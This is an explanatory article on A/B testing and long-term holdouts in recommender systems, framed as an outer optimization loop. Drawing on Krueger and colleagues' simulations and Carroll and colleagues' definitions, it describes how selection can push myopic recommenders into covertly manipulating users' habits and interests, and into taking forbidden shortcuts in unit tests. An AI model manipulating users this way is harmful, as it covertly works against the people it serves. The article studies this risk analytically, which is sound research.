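# A/B testing and long-term holdouts as an optimization loop on users

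## How do platforms experiment on their users, and why call it an optimization loop?

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Each group is called an arm. In the simplest case, the control arm keeps the current product and the treatment arm gets a changed one. Because assignment is random, the two arms are alike on average in age, habits and everything else, so a difference in behaviour that is too large to be luck comes from the change. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the software that picks what people see online, the winner then becomes or remains the working version. The next version tested has to beat that winner to replace it.

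Companies run such tests on prices, advertising, notifications, and the order in which posts or videos appear. They mostly watch two kinds of outcome, engagement and retention. Engagement is what a user does with an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, or a minute of watching. Retention is whether users come back, measured for example by the share who are active on a later day or in a later month. Many companies also name a north-star metric, the long-term outcome they want to raise, such as the number of daily active users six months later.

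### What a recommender does

Much of the testing concerns recommender systems, which choose and order items for each user. X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, has published code for its main feed, and the steps are typical. The program gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the network. It drops duplicates, old posts and posts by people the user has blocked. A neural network then takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen reactions, from a like or a reply to a block or a report. Finally the program adds these up into one score:

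$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(x)$$

Here $p_i(x)$ is the estimated probability of reaction $i$ to post $x$, and $w_i$ is the value attached to that reaction. Blocks and reports have negative values. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

The values matter as much as the predictions. In an invented example, a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.20. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.24 and goes first. If the value of a reply is cut to 5, the scores become 0.15 and 0.14, and A goes first. This changes the feed for every user of the service, even though the predictions stay the same.

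*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It reports that the core of a ranking algorithm is usually a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. It also reports that platforms find it hard to work out which values would raise retention most, and have no agreed method for doing so. This is one reason they run so many tests.

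### One change, from idea to launch

Pinterest, where people browse and save images, has described one ranking change in unusual detail. When a user taps an image to enlarge it, the company records a "closeup", which normally counts as engagement. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) report that many closeups last less than a second, and that users were then much less likely to save anything and more likely to leave the app. They aimed to predict these "shallow closeups" and give the prediction a negative value in the ranking score.

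The team first tested the penalty offline, using logged data, so no user was exposed to the change. They compared seven versions, which differed in how short a closeup had to be to be penalized and in whether a later action, such as a save, excused it. Very short cut-offs caught too few cases to matter, while long ones penalized closeups that had nothing wrong with them. A cut-off of one second looked best.

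Pinterest then tested the change on live users. Its home feed experiments run on 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. The overall numbers for the home feed improved, and a company that stopped there would probably have launched the change. But over time, retention and engagement began to fall among "non-core" users, whom Pinterest identifies by their patterns of use. The change was also drawing activity away from other parts of the app. The team reexamined the logs, found that half a second was a better cut-off for non-core users, adjusted the size of the penalty and ran a second test for a month. In that test, successful sessions (visits with at least one meaningful action) rose by 0.16% and total time spent by 0.35%, users hid and reported fewer items, and retention trends were positive in both groups.

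Detecting effects this small requires large test groups. The random error in a comparison shrinks only with the square root of the number of users, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can detect a change of 0.16% in weeks, which a small website could never do.

Google's live search experiments usually start even smaller, with 0.1% of people, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. Analysts then compare the groups on a long list of measures, including what people click, how many queries they make, how many queries they abandon and how long they take to make their first click.

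A good result still needs a decision. The decision to give a tested version to all users is a launch, and at many companies a meeting makes it. At the Chinese games company NetEase, as described by Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, the meeting is called Launch Review. Its members weigh the offline evidence, the effects in the live test, the readiness of the code, and the guardrail metrics, which are measures that a new version must not worsen beyond a set limit. In its strict form a guardrail is a veto. If $m_k$ is a protected measure for which higher is better, and $\epsilon_k$ the loss the company will tolerate, the new version passes only if

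$$m_k(\text{new}) - m_k(\text{old}) \ge -\epsilon_k \quad \text{for every protected measure } k.$$

Some guardrails are strict, and no gain on other metrics can make up for a breach. Others are more flexible. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at the video company Kuaishou that treats a breach as a warning and sends the change to human reviewers. A change with a large enough benefit can go ahead despite moderate damage. How much a guardrail protects users therefore depends on what it measures and who may waive it.

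### How many tests, and how long

Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The public figures it cites include more than 25,000 a year at Booking.com, about 100,000 at Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" at Meta.

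Only some of these experiments end in a launch. In 2023, Google counted 16,871 live experiments and 4,781 launches for its search engine alone, or about one launch for every three and a half experiments. This is at best a rough pass rate, because the two counts may not cover exactly the same changes.

Typical tests last from 3 days to 3 months. A social network, whose users visit daily, can sometimes finish in under a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book. In an earlier survey of 13 organizations, most experiments ran for two weeks or less. At least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or longer, but these are exceptions.

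In the standard problem Sigerson and colleagues use, a company has changed a ranking algorithm and has seven days of data on clicks, comments and return visits, but wants to know the effect on daily active users after six months. Participants agreed that platforms care most about such long-term outcomes and that ordinary tests are too short to observe them. Companies therefore extrapolate, sometimes with a surrogate index, which predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term measures. The participants also agreed that test results are only one of several inputs to a launch decision, and that people also consider costs and benefits the metrics miss.

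### Models that learn for the next click, and models that learn for later

Platforms run these tests around models that also learn from users, and it matters a good deal how far into the future the models' training target extends.

A myopic learner trains only on the immediate result of each prediction or action. A model that estimates whether this user will click this post is the standard example. A long-horizon learner trains on the sum of results over many steps, usually by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest write the ideal target for retention in this form (slightly simplified):

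$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the numbers in the model that training adjusts. $R_t$ is 1 if the user returns and stays active within a set period after recommendation $t$, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later results. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a return visit ten steps ahead counts about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one. At $\gamma = 0$, only the first term remains, and the learner is myopic.

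A myopic click predictor will rank a sensational headline high even if it leaves readers annoyed, because the annoyance comes after the click and never enters the training. The predictor misses delayed gains for the same reason. If a certain kind of video gets people into the habit of opening the app at night, training doesn't reward the myopic model for the habit, so it isn't pushed to find more videos like it. A long-horizon learner is rewarded for the habit.

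*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this point. A recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. If the environment allows the second way, an incentive is present. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn to use it, however much training it had. Making a learner myopic is one way to hide the incentive. Krueger and colleagues add that hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour, because a myopic recommender can still change its users by accident, without having learned to.

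The worry about testing is most interesting where the models are myopic, but not all of them are. The Pinterest team says reinforcement learning is hard to run in production because it needs a great deal of interaction data, has to choose among an enormous number of possible items, and depends on rewards that may not carry over from a home feed to a search page. As a compromise, Pinterest uses ordinary prediction models trained partly on a discounted count of what a user does later in the same session. YouTube does use reinforcement learning to rank videos.

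### Two loops

Put the learning and the testing together and there are two optimizations, one inside the other. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, state them compactly in their account of a YouTube system that automates part of the work. The inner loop is

$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D}; \theta, \Phi)$$

and the outer loop is

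$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi} \; \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\Phi) \le C.$$

In the inner loop, a training program adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimize a loss on logged data $\mathcal{D}$. The loss is only a loose proxy for what the company wants. For example, it might measure errors in predicting clicks. The configuration $\Phi$ is everything the training program takes as given, including the network's design, the training method and the definition of reward.

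The outer loop searches for the configuration whose trained model scores best on the north-star metric $\mathcal{M}$, within limits $C$ such as training cost. Human researchers have traditionally done this search. They think of a new $\Phi$, the training program produces the matching $\theta^*$, software assigns users to arms, and people compare how users in each arm behaved and decide. In the Pinterest case, the training program fitted the ranking model, while the one-second cut-off and the size of the penalty belonged to $\Phi$. $\Phi$ can naturally include parts of the product that involve no learning, such as the wording of a notification, since companies choose those by the same kind of test.

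Nobody solves the second formula outright. What happens in practice is closer to a climb, one comparison at a time:

$$\Phi_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \Phi' & \text{if } \Phi' \text{ beats } \Phi_t \text{ on the launch metrics and the guardrails hold} \\ \Phi_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The process is a loop because each launch changes the product against which the company judges the next idea, and the gains accumulate. At NetEase, engineers picked changes drafted by AI agents for live testing. In eight of nine launch reviews, the change raised total viewing and reading time, by between 1.0% and 1.7% each. These gains sum to 10.83%, though Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the sum as a single measured effect. The true total is probably lower, because picking winners from noisy results also tends to favour changes that got lucky. Still, an increase of anything near a tenth in the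 time people spend is considerable, even though each step was small.

The optimization also uses a different measure from the one in the formula. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things people might mean by saying that a platform "maximizes" something. One of them involves a holdout, a group of users from whom the company withholds one or many changes for months or years to measure long-term effects.

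| Objective | Purpose | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | Rank items for one user | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |
| Launch | Decide on a feature, usually after 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
| Holdout | Set team goals over 6–12 months | Change in impressions, daily active users, quality |
| Topline | Set goals for a team or the company | Daily active users, revenue, quality |

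The inner loop optimizes for the first row. The company uses the outer loop to pursue the last row, but mostly bases its decisions on the second. The claim that "the algorithm maximizes retention" may therefore be roughly true of the company, which keeps choosing among models, even if it is false of every model in the product.

### What would count as manipulation

Selection for retention is harmless if people stay because they are served well. Saying when it is harmful requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing proposals by four features.

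The first is incentive, which a system has when changing a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences improves its score. The second is intent, which here implies nothing about a machine's mind. A system has intent if one can understand its behaviour as the product of some reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. This definition is meant to separate a reliable pattern from an accident. The third is covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The fourth is harm, and one proposal counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it.

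In one example they give, a recommender that optimizes for engagement could steer people into a long video series and exploit the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because one has already put time into it. Viewers would keep watching after they had lost interest, without understanding why.

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion mainly in being covert. Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion when people know that someone is trying to influence them and meaningfully accept it, and coercion when they know but do not accept it. Influence is not a problem in itself. A program that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn faster is supposed to change its users, and they may have asked it to.

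Manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary product improvement in data because both can raise the same numbers. A faster page or a more relevant search result brings people back by giving them more of what they already wanted, while a manipulative design influences them without their knowledge and to their detriment. Either could explain Pinterest's 0.35% increase in time spent. The fall in hidden and reported items favours ordinary improvement, but people at a launch meeting who looked only at time spent would not see that evidence.

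None of the four features is easy to apply. Many recommenders may already count as covert, since hardly anyone understands how they work. Judging harm requires a comparison with how the person would have been otherwise, and there is no neutral feed to use as a baseline. For these reasons, Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition. It seems reasonable to treat a case with all four features as clear manipulation, and in other cases to state which feature is missing or doubtful. In A/B testing, intent will often be the doubtful one, because the people at a launch meeting plan to raise retention but may not know why a particular version raises it.

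Carroll and colleagues suggest that the outer loop may matter even without reinforcement learning, because repeatedly training, retraining and tuning models for short-term metrics might push towards long-term manipulative strategies that increase profits. They offer no measurement of this from a live platform. When people pick winners by engagement and retention thousands of times a year, do they select for designs that manipulate users, even if every model in the product predicts only the next click? If so, how much of what people fear from reinforcement learning could this selection cause without it?

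## Can choosing between versions produce manipulation that no part of the system plans?

In principle it can. Suppose some versions of a product change users in ways that raise its metrics, and people use those metrics to choose between versions. The versions that change users in these ways will then tend to survive, even if nobody designed them to do so and no model in the product optimizes for anything beyond the next click. Natural selection similarly produces camouflage in moths without any moth planning it. Whether the argument applies to a real platform depends on four premises, any of which can be false.

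### The argument as premises

1. The versions in a test differ in how they change users over time, and not only in how users first react to them.
2. Users stay in one arm long enough for the change to show.
3. The change raises the metric that decides the test.
4. The winner becomes the base for the next round.

If all four hold, many rounds of testing will move the product towards designs that change users in whatever way the metric favours.

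If the versions do not differ in how they change users, selection can act only on immediate reactions. For example, one version might load images faster, which people like as much in week ten as in week one. How often real versions differ in how they change users depends on where the versions come from. Rohde (2024), in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, points out that A/B testing measures how well a system performs but does not determine what to test next. Designers usually find a candidate by optimizing a loose proxy for performance, so any effect a new recommender has on people's habits is typically a side effect. A designer can also propose a habit-forming feature on purpose, but then the effect is planned.

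If users pass through an arm too quickly, the test records only how they react at first. The same happens if the company reassigns users every day, because each arm then holds people with the same mix of past experience. How long is long enough? Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, gives a model in which a short test gets the answer backwards. New users arrive at a constant rate, and in each period a user leaves for good with probability

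$$(1-q)(1-e),$$

where $q$ is the quality of the recommendations and $e$ stands for everything else that makes this person likely to stay, which the system cannot observe. The old algorithm serves one segment of users well ($q = 0.75$) and another badly ($q = 0.25$). The new one is slightly worse for the first segment (0.70) and much better for the second (0.44).

In a one-period test, the new algorithm raises average quality from 0.625 to 0.637, and fewer people leave. If the company launches it, the number of users grows for two periods and then declines. It falls below the old level around the seventh period and settles roughly 3.5% lower. The larger group gets slightly lower quality, and the effect of that takes longer to show. In Ma's model, only the mix of remaining users changes, not anyone's tastes or habits, but here too a test can end before the effect that matters appears.

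The change in users also has to raise the metric. A change that doesn't affect the metric has no influence on which version wins, and one that lowers the metric counts against the version that caused it. The same process can therefore work against manipulation, as it plausibly would with misleading headlines. They attract clicks at first but later make readers trust the site less, so a company that measures return visits for long enough to detect the loss of trust would drop them.

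A manipulative version can win a single test, but manipulation builds up only if later tests start from the winners of earlier ones. Companies do carry winners forward, mostly as code and settings, and *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that also keeps a record of what was learned from past tests. The winner's advantage must also be real and last after launch. In their account of automated research at NetEase, Zhang and colleagues describe a failure they call the KEEP ratchet, in which a change wins through random noise and becomes the baseline for later comparisons. The log can then show progress that nobody can reproduce. Lucky wins like these cannot build up any design, manipulative or not.

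If all four premises hold, it follows only that the product will come to change its users. To conclude that it will manipulate them, we also need to know that some of the versions companies try raise the metric by covert and harmful means, and that these versions do at least as well as the honest ones. That is an empirical question, which the logic of selection doesn't settle.

### An example with numbers

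Suppose a company tests two designs for an app. Both use the same click predictor and differ only in something outside it, such as when the app sends notifications. In arm A, the probability that a user returns in a given week stays at 0.51. In arm B, it starts at 0.50 and rises by one percentage point a week because the notifications gradually form a habit. Arm A has the higher return rate in the first week and arm B has it from the third week on, so the result of the test depends on when the company measures it.

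| Length of test | A, every week | B, last week | B, average | Kept on last week's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.500 | A |
| 2 weeks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.505 | Tie |
| 4 weeks | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.515 | B |
| 8 weeks | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.535 | B |

A company that tests for one week keeps A, while a company that tests for eight weeks keeps B, which wins 0.57 to 0.51. The click predictor is myopic throughout. It receives no information about the habit, and its objective doesn't reward creating one. The people at the launch meeting may not know about the habit either, since they see only that more users of B came back.

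The example can be put more generally. Write the return probability in week $t$ as

$$r(t) = b + c\,(t-1),$$

where $b$ is the design's immediate appeal and $c$ is the amount by which it changes users each week. A company that judges a test of $T$ weeks by the final week is choosing the design with the highest $b + c\,(T-1)$. If it goes by the average over the whole test, it is choosing the highest $b + c\,(T-1)/2$. In both cases, the longer the test, the more weight falls on the change in users.

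With $T = 1$ the change gets no weight, but this doesn't make short tests safe. Designs with a strong immediate pull may also tend to form habits, and if they do, choosing for $b$ will also raise $c$, much as breeding animals for one trait can alter another.

The next round shows why it matters that winners become the base. The company now has B, and someone proposes C, which starts at 0.53 and stays there. People like C better than B from the first day, but after eight weeks it loses by 0.53 to 0.57. Someone else proposes D, which starts at 0.50 like B but rises by 1.5 points a week. It reaches 0.605 in week eight and replaces B. After three comparisons the company has turned down two designs with more immediate appeal, A and C, and adopted two that work by changing people. (The rise can't go on forever, of course, since a probability stops at 1.)

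B could produce these figures without being manipulative. It could be an app that takes a few weeks to learn and then saves people time, or the software could have adapted while the users stayed the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a platform temporarily boosted reminder videos late at night for some users. In its framework, an effect that outlasts the boost comes from the recommender, which has learned from how people responded and now shows them a different feed. A rising line in one arm is therefore weak evidence that users' habits or tastes have changed.

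### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues formalized the argument and tested it in simulations. They call an incentive "revealed" to the learner if it is present and not hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if the learner actually behaves in the way the incentive rewards.

If some kinds of reader are harder to predict than others, a news site that aims to predict clicks accurately has an incentive to drive the unpredictable readers away. A myopic learner doesn't account for how its choices affect who comes back, so the incentive is hidden from it. The incentive is revealed to a program that compares several such learners after a while, because those that lost their unpredictable readers now score better. The system might still not pursue it, perhaps because working out which articles drive people away is too hard, or because there are easier ways to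 gain accuracy.

The distinction matters in practice because engineers often hide incentives without meaning to. They train a model on stored data, or only on immediate results, and it behaves well. Then someone adds a layer that tunes or selects models, and the behaviour changes even though the performance measure stays the same. Krueger and colleagues also distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to leave them alone. Hiding the incentive achieves only the first.

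The main outer loop was population-based training, an existing method that trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the program measures each learner's performance and replaces the weights and settings of the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to every learner's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. This cycle repeats many times within one training run. Because the program copies weights as well as settings, it has more control over the result than most methods for tuning a model.

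### Two tests with a forbidden shortcut

Krueger and colleagues built two very small problems, each with an intended way to do well and a second way that works by changing the environment. They call these unit tests, after the checks programmers run on pieces of code, and a learner fails if it uses the second way. The problems are simple enough that a learner should have no trouble pursuing an incentive if it is revealed.

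In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at every step and is scored on squared error. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each always gives the lowest expected error at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for $y_2$, $y_1$ does not vary at the next step and can be predicted exactly. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected error on $y_2$ each time and removes the whole variance of $y_1$ from the error one step later. If that variance is above 0.25, the shortcut lowers total error in the long run. Ordinary training doesn't find it, because each update reduces only the current error.

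In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one.

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent half a point now and loses it a full point at the next step, whatever it did before. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Despite its name, defection is the behaviour the designers want, because they have set the discount factor to zero so that only the present reward should matter. An agent that cooperates is giving up present reward for future reward anyway. Similarly, a recommender meant to predict the next click should not give up clicks today to shape its audience for tomorrow.

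Without an outer loop, the standard learners passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training and large populations, they often failed, even though each learner was still fully myopic. The populations in the dilemma had 10, 100 or 1,000 members, and larger ones failed more because they were more likely to contain an outlier that happened to invest, which the program then copied. Shorter intervals also led to more failures because the program copied more often.

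The reward table shows how this happens. A learner that switches to defection earns 1/2 once, because it had cooperated earlier, and −1/2 at every step after that. Learners that keep cooperating earn 0, so they are ahead in most of the program's comparisons, and the program copies them.

Part of the explanation may be that the outer loop looks further ahead than the learners do, but Krueger and colleagues also found failures with an interval of one step, where it does not. They suggest a second mechanism, which is that a learner's current behavior correlates with its past behavior. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its current reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

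They ran two control experiments to separate the two mechanisms. In one, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used reinforcement learning to maximize the total reward over the interval. Failures appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the time horizon is the cause. In the other, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, again with a discount factor of zero. In ten of 30 runs, the agent ended up mostly cooperating. An agent that nearly always repeats its last action encounters mainly two cells of the table, cooperation after cooperation (0) and defection after defection (−1/2), and based on these two cells cooperation looks about as good as defection or better. The result required a particular starting state and one artificial memory, and without them the agent always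 learned to defect. Still, it shows that setting a learner to ignore the future does not guarantee that it will.

The second mechanism fits A/B testing fairly well. A user who is in arm B today was also in it yesterday and last week, so even if the company measures only a single day's visits, it is measuring people whom several weeks of B have already affected.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that targets this link between a learner and its past. In this method, $N$ learners work in $N$ copies of the environment, and each learner moves to another copy at every step. If there are more learners than steps between comparisons, no learner visits the same copy twice before the next comparison. A learner that gives up immediate reward to improve its environment therefore passes the benefit to its rivals, and it loses its lead when the program selects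 which learners to copy.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in some cases with small populations and short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning experiments, no run with context swapping settled on cooperation.

Reassigning users between arms every day would have a similar effect on a platform. But companies usually keep people in one arm for the length of a test to see effects that build up, including lasting benefits to users. This also lets them select for lasting changes in users.

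### The simulated news recommender

The unit tests show that the mechanism exists, but they don't resemble a product. Krueger and colleagues therefore also built a simple model of a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Two things then change:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat y} \qquad\qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + 0.003$$

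Here $g_x$ is the loyalty of user type $x$, which determines how often such users visit, and $W_{x,\hat y}$ is their interest in the type of article at the top, $\hat y$. Users come back more if they see things they like, and seeing a type of article makes them somewhat more interested in it. The program then rescales that user type's interests, so that as interest in one subject grows, interest in the others shrinks.

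The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article the user would click. The experiment compared 20 learners with population-based training against 20 without it, over 20 trials with matching random seeds in the two conditions. Every ten steps, the program copied the most accurate learners but left out the usual random changes to their settings. It could use only the variation that arose by chance during training, so nobody had to put a manipulative version into the population.

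Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made both users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests drifted further from where they began. In a typical run, one type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

More accurate recommenders might change their users more even without selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners with the same accuracy. Learners under selection changed users more than the others did when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. This is probably because only fairly strong learners can exploit the possibility of changing users at all. If this carries over to real products, a company could test a weak model, find nothing wrong, and encounter the problem only after improving the model.

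The results held across a range of parameters, as long as the user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users could change faster than their interests. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under selection, and without selection it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuited to this setting because the copies of the site become different over time, so the best recommendation in one is no longer the best in another. This limitation matters because the news site is the closest of their experiments to the systems people worry about.

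### How far a company resembles the simulation

The users in the news experiment were susceptible by assumption, since their interest in an article always rose after exposure. Recommenders without an outer loop shifted their users too. The experiment showed that selection can speed up and enlarge such shifts if they are possible. It provides no evidence about how easily real people change or how large the effect would be on a live platform.

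The simulated program also selected for accuracy, while companies usually select for engagement and retention. An accuracy score favours users who are easy to predict, including those who predictably ignore most of what they see, whereas a retention score favours users who return. Both can reward changing people, but they reward different changes, and the narrowing of the audience in the simulation may not happen at a company that wants as many users as possible.

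The two processes also copy different things, which probably weakens the analogy most. Population-based training copies a learner's weights, so if a network has learned by chance how to shift its users, the next generation inherits the whole behaviour. A company that launches a new ranking formula or notification schedule mostly passes on code and settings, then retrains its models on new data. A quirk that appeared by chance in one set of weights may then disappear. Selection can therefore act on a harmful effect only if the settings reliably produce it. This rules out many of the accidents that the simulated program could preserve, but not the eight-week example, where the notification schedule produced the habit and would do so again wherever the company used it.

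Companies also separate their arms less than the simulation did. Each simulated learner had its own users and data, but on many platforms the algorithms being compared train on data pooled from both arms. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias, because each algorithm's performance depends partly on data its competitor produced. The paper reports signs of it in a test on a recommender with millions of users. The company had assigned whole countries to one arm or the other, and the new algorithm promoted recently published items. In the control countries, people engaged more with those items if their country's viewing before the test had overlapped more with that of the treated countries, apparently because what the system learned in one arm affected the other.

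A company can keep the data apart by training each algorithm only on its own arm, splitting the items as well as the users, or assigning whole clusters of similar users together. But an algorithm with less data performs worse, and Brennan and colleagues warn that the loss may differ between the arms, which creates a new bias. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) lists further reasons why companies share data. Pooling speeds up learning, and keeping the data separate can mean training and storing two neural networks. The paper also considers whether sharing can change which algorithm appears better, which matters more for selection than an error in the size of the gap.

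Sharing data between arms somewhat resembles context swapping, since one arm's investment can benefit its rival. If version B gets people to try unfamiliar videos and the system learns from their reactions, version A improves too, and B's lead shrinks. But people who form a habit in arm B stay there, and their extra visits count only for B. Data sharing should therefore weaken selection for better information much more than selection for changed users. If anything, this favors versions that change users rather than protecting users from them, although nobody seems to have measured it.

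Scale is harder to compare. The simulated program chose among 20 learners every ten steps, while a typical A/B test compares a few versions and takes weeks. But large companies run very many tests, and whether their combined selection pressure is comparable to that of reinforcement learning is a separate question.

### What later work adds

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the outer loop of training, retraining and tuning might push real products towards manipulation, and for this they cited the study with the simulated news site. The two papers also share an author, David Krueger, so the later one shouldn't count as independent support. Independent replications of the simulations are hard to find.

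Theory has gone further. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that ordinary retraining can also produce long-horizon behaviour, with no selection among rival versions. They consider a recommender that estimates, for each possible item $a$ and user situation $s$, a long-term result such as the total time the user will spend in this session. Call the estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$. The recommender always shows the item with the highest estimate:

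$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat Q(s,a).$$

The system predicts and chooses under this rule without planning. The company then collects data on how sessions went, trains the predictor on it, deploys the new version and repeats the cycle. Each round of training estimates the long-term value of items given the system's current behaviour, and each deployment improves the behaviour given those estimates. These are the two alternating steps of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. If the estimates are accurate enough, the system converges on the behaviour that reinforcement learning would have found. In effect, it optimizes over the longest period covered by the metrics it predicts.

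The proof has caveats, because accurate estimates are hard to get, users and content change all the time, and real platforms filter and reorder results before showing them. It also doesn't resolve the strict form of the puzzle, because a model that predicts a whole session's viewing time predicts more than the next click. But that model and one that predicts only the next click can differ by a single line in the definition of the training target. An engineer might reasonably call both myopic, since both score one item at a time.

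In one of the same paper's constructed examples, influencing a person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps. It then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step and eventually turning negative. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence has the higher total over horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and the lower total over any shorter or longer horizon. If the steps were weeks, a company judging by the total would reject the influence after a one-month or six-month test but accept it after a ten-week test. No test length is safe for every kind of influence, and lengthening a test to screen out one kind can lead the company to accept another.

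### Whether anyone intends it

If selection did produce a design that covertly worked against its users, whether it counted as manipulation would depend on the definition. Some definitions require intent, and here no person or model planned to influence anybody in this way.

Manipulation may not require a plan. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Baron, for whom a manipulator need not be aware of an intent to manipulate, and need only pursue some aim while being reckless about the means. A launch committee that wants retention and never asks why a version raises it could meet this description. Carroll and colleagues also attribute a stricter definition to Ashton, which counts a result as intended only if the system foresaw that its action would cause it. Under that definition, neither the click predictor nor the committee would have intended to manipulate users.

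Another way is to treat the whole process as a single system. Kenton and colleagues, whose work the same paper discusses, define an agent roughly as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. The click predictor in the eight-week example does not meet this definition with respect to the habit. If the notifications stopped forming habits, its predictions might shift, but it would not switch to another way of forming them. The company and its testing programme together do meet the definition, because if B no longer brought people back, the next test would show it and the company would choose something else. The company's choice depends on the effect, even though that dependence is spread across software, statistics and a meeting.

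This also answers an objection that Carroll and colleagues raise against leaving intent out of the definition. A system that tries things at random may do something covert and harmful once, and calling that manipulation seems too harsh because it was an accident. A new version in its first test is in much the same position. But once the company has compared it with the alternative, kept it because its effect on users raised the metric, and shown it to everyone, the effect is no longer an accident in that sense and has become a regular part of how the product works.

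## How do companies measure effects that take months to appear?

Many lasting changes in users happen too slowly for an ordinary two-week test to detect. In the first days, users also react simply because something is different, and this reaction can be larger than the effect the company wants to measure.

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two patterns in tests at Microsoft. With a novelty effect, people use a feature because it is new, and the effect fades. With a primacy effect, people take time to adopt the feature, and the effect grows. Both come from user learning, a lasting change in users' behavior caused by what a product has shown them.

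In one test, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button at the top of its news homepage with a button that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the page rose by 4.7%, clicks on the button by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%. But the increase in clicks on the replaced button shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think people were clicking out of habit, expecting their webmail, and then trying the neighbouring button to see whether it had changed too. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying more people. In another test, a bug gave users a blank page, and page impressions rose sharply because people kept reloading it.

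Effects on retention are usually slower. At the industry workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues, participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users can have a half-life of around a month. By this they meant the time the effect needs to reach half its final size. If the effect follows an exponential curve, the share of it present after $t$ days is

$$1 - 2^{-t/30},$$

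which is 15% after one week, 28% after two weeks and 75% after 60 days. A change that will eventually raise daily active users by 1% has then raised them by only 0.28% on day 14. Detecting an effect 3.6 times smaller takes about 13 times as many users, so a two-week test may well end with no visible result. In some experiments, even the sign of the effect later reversed.

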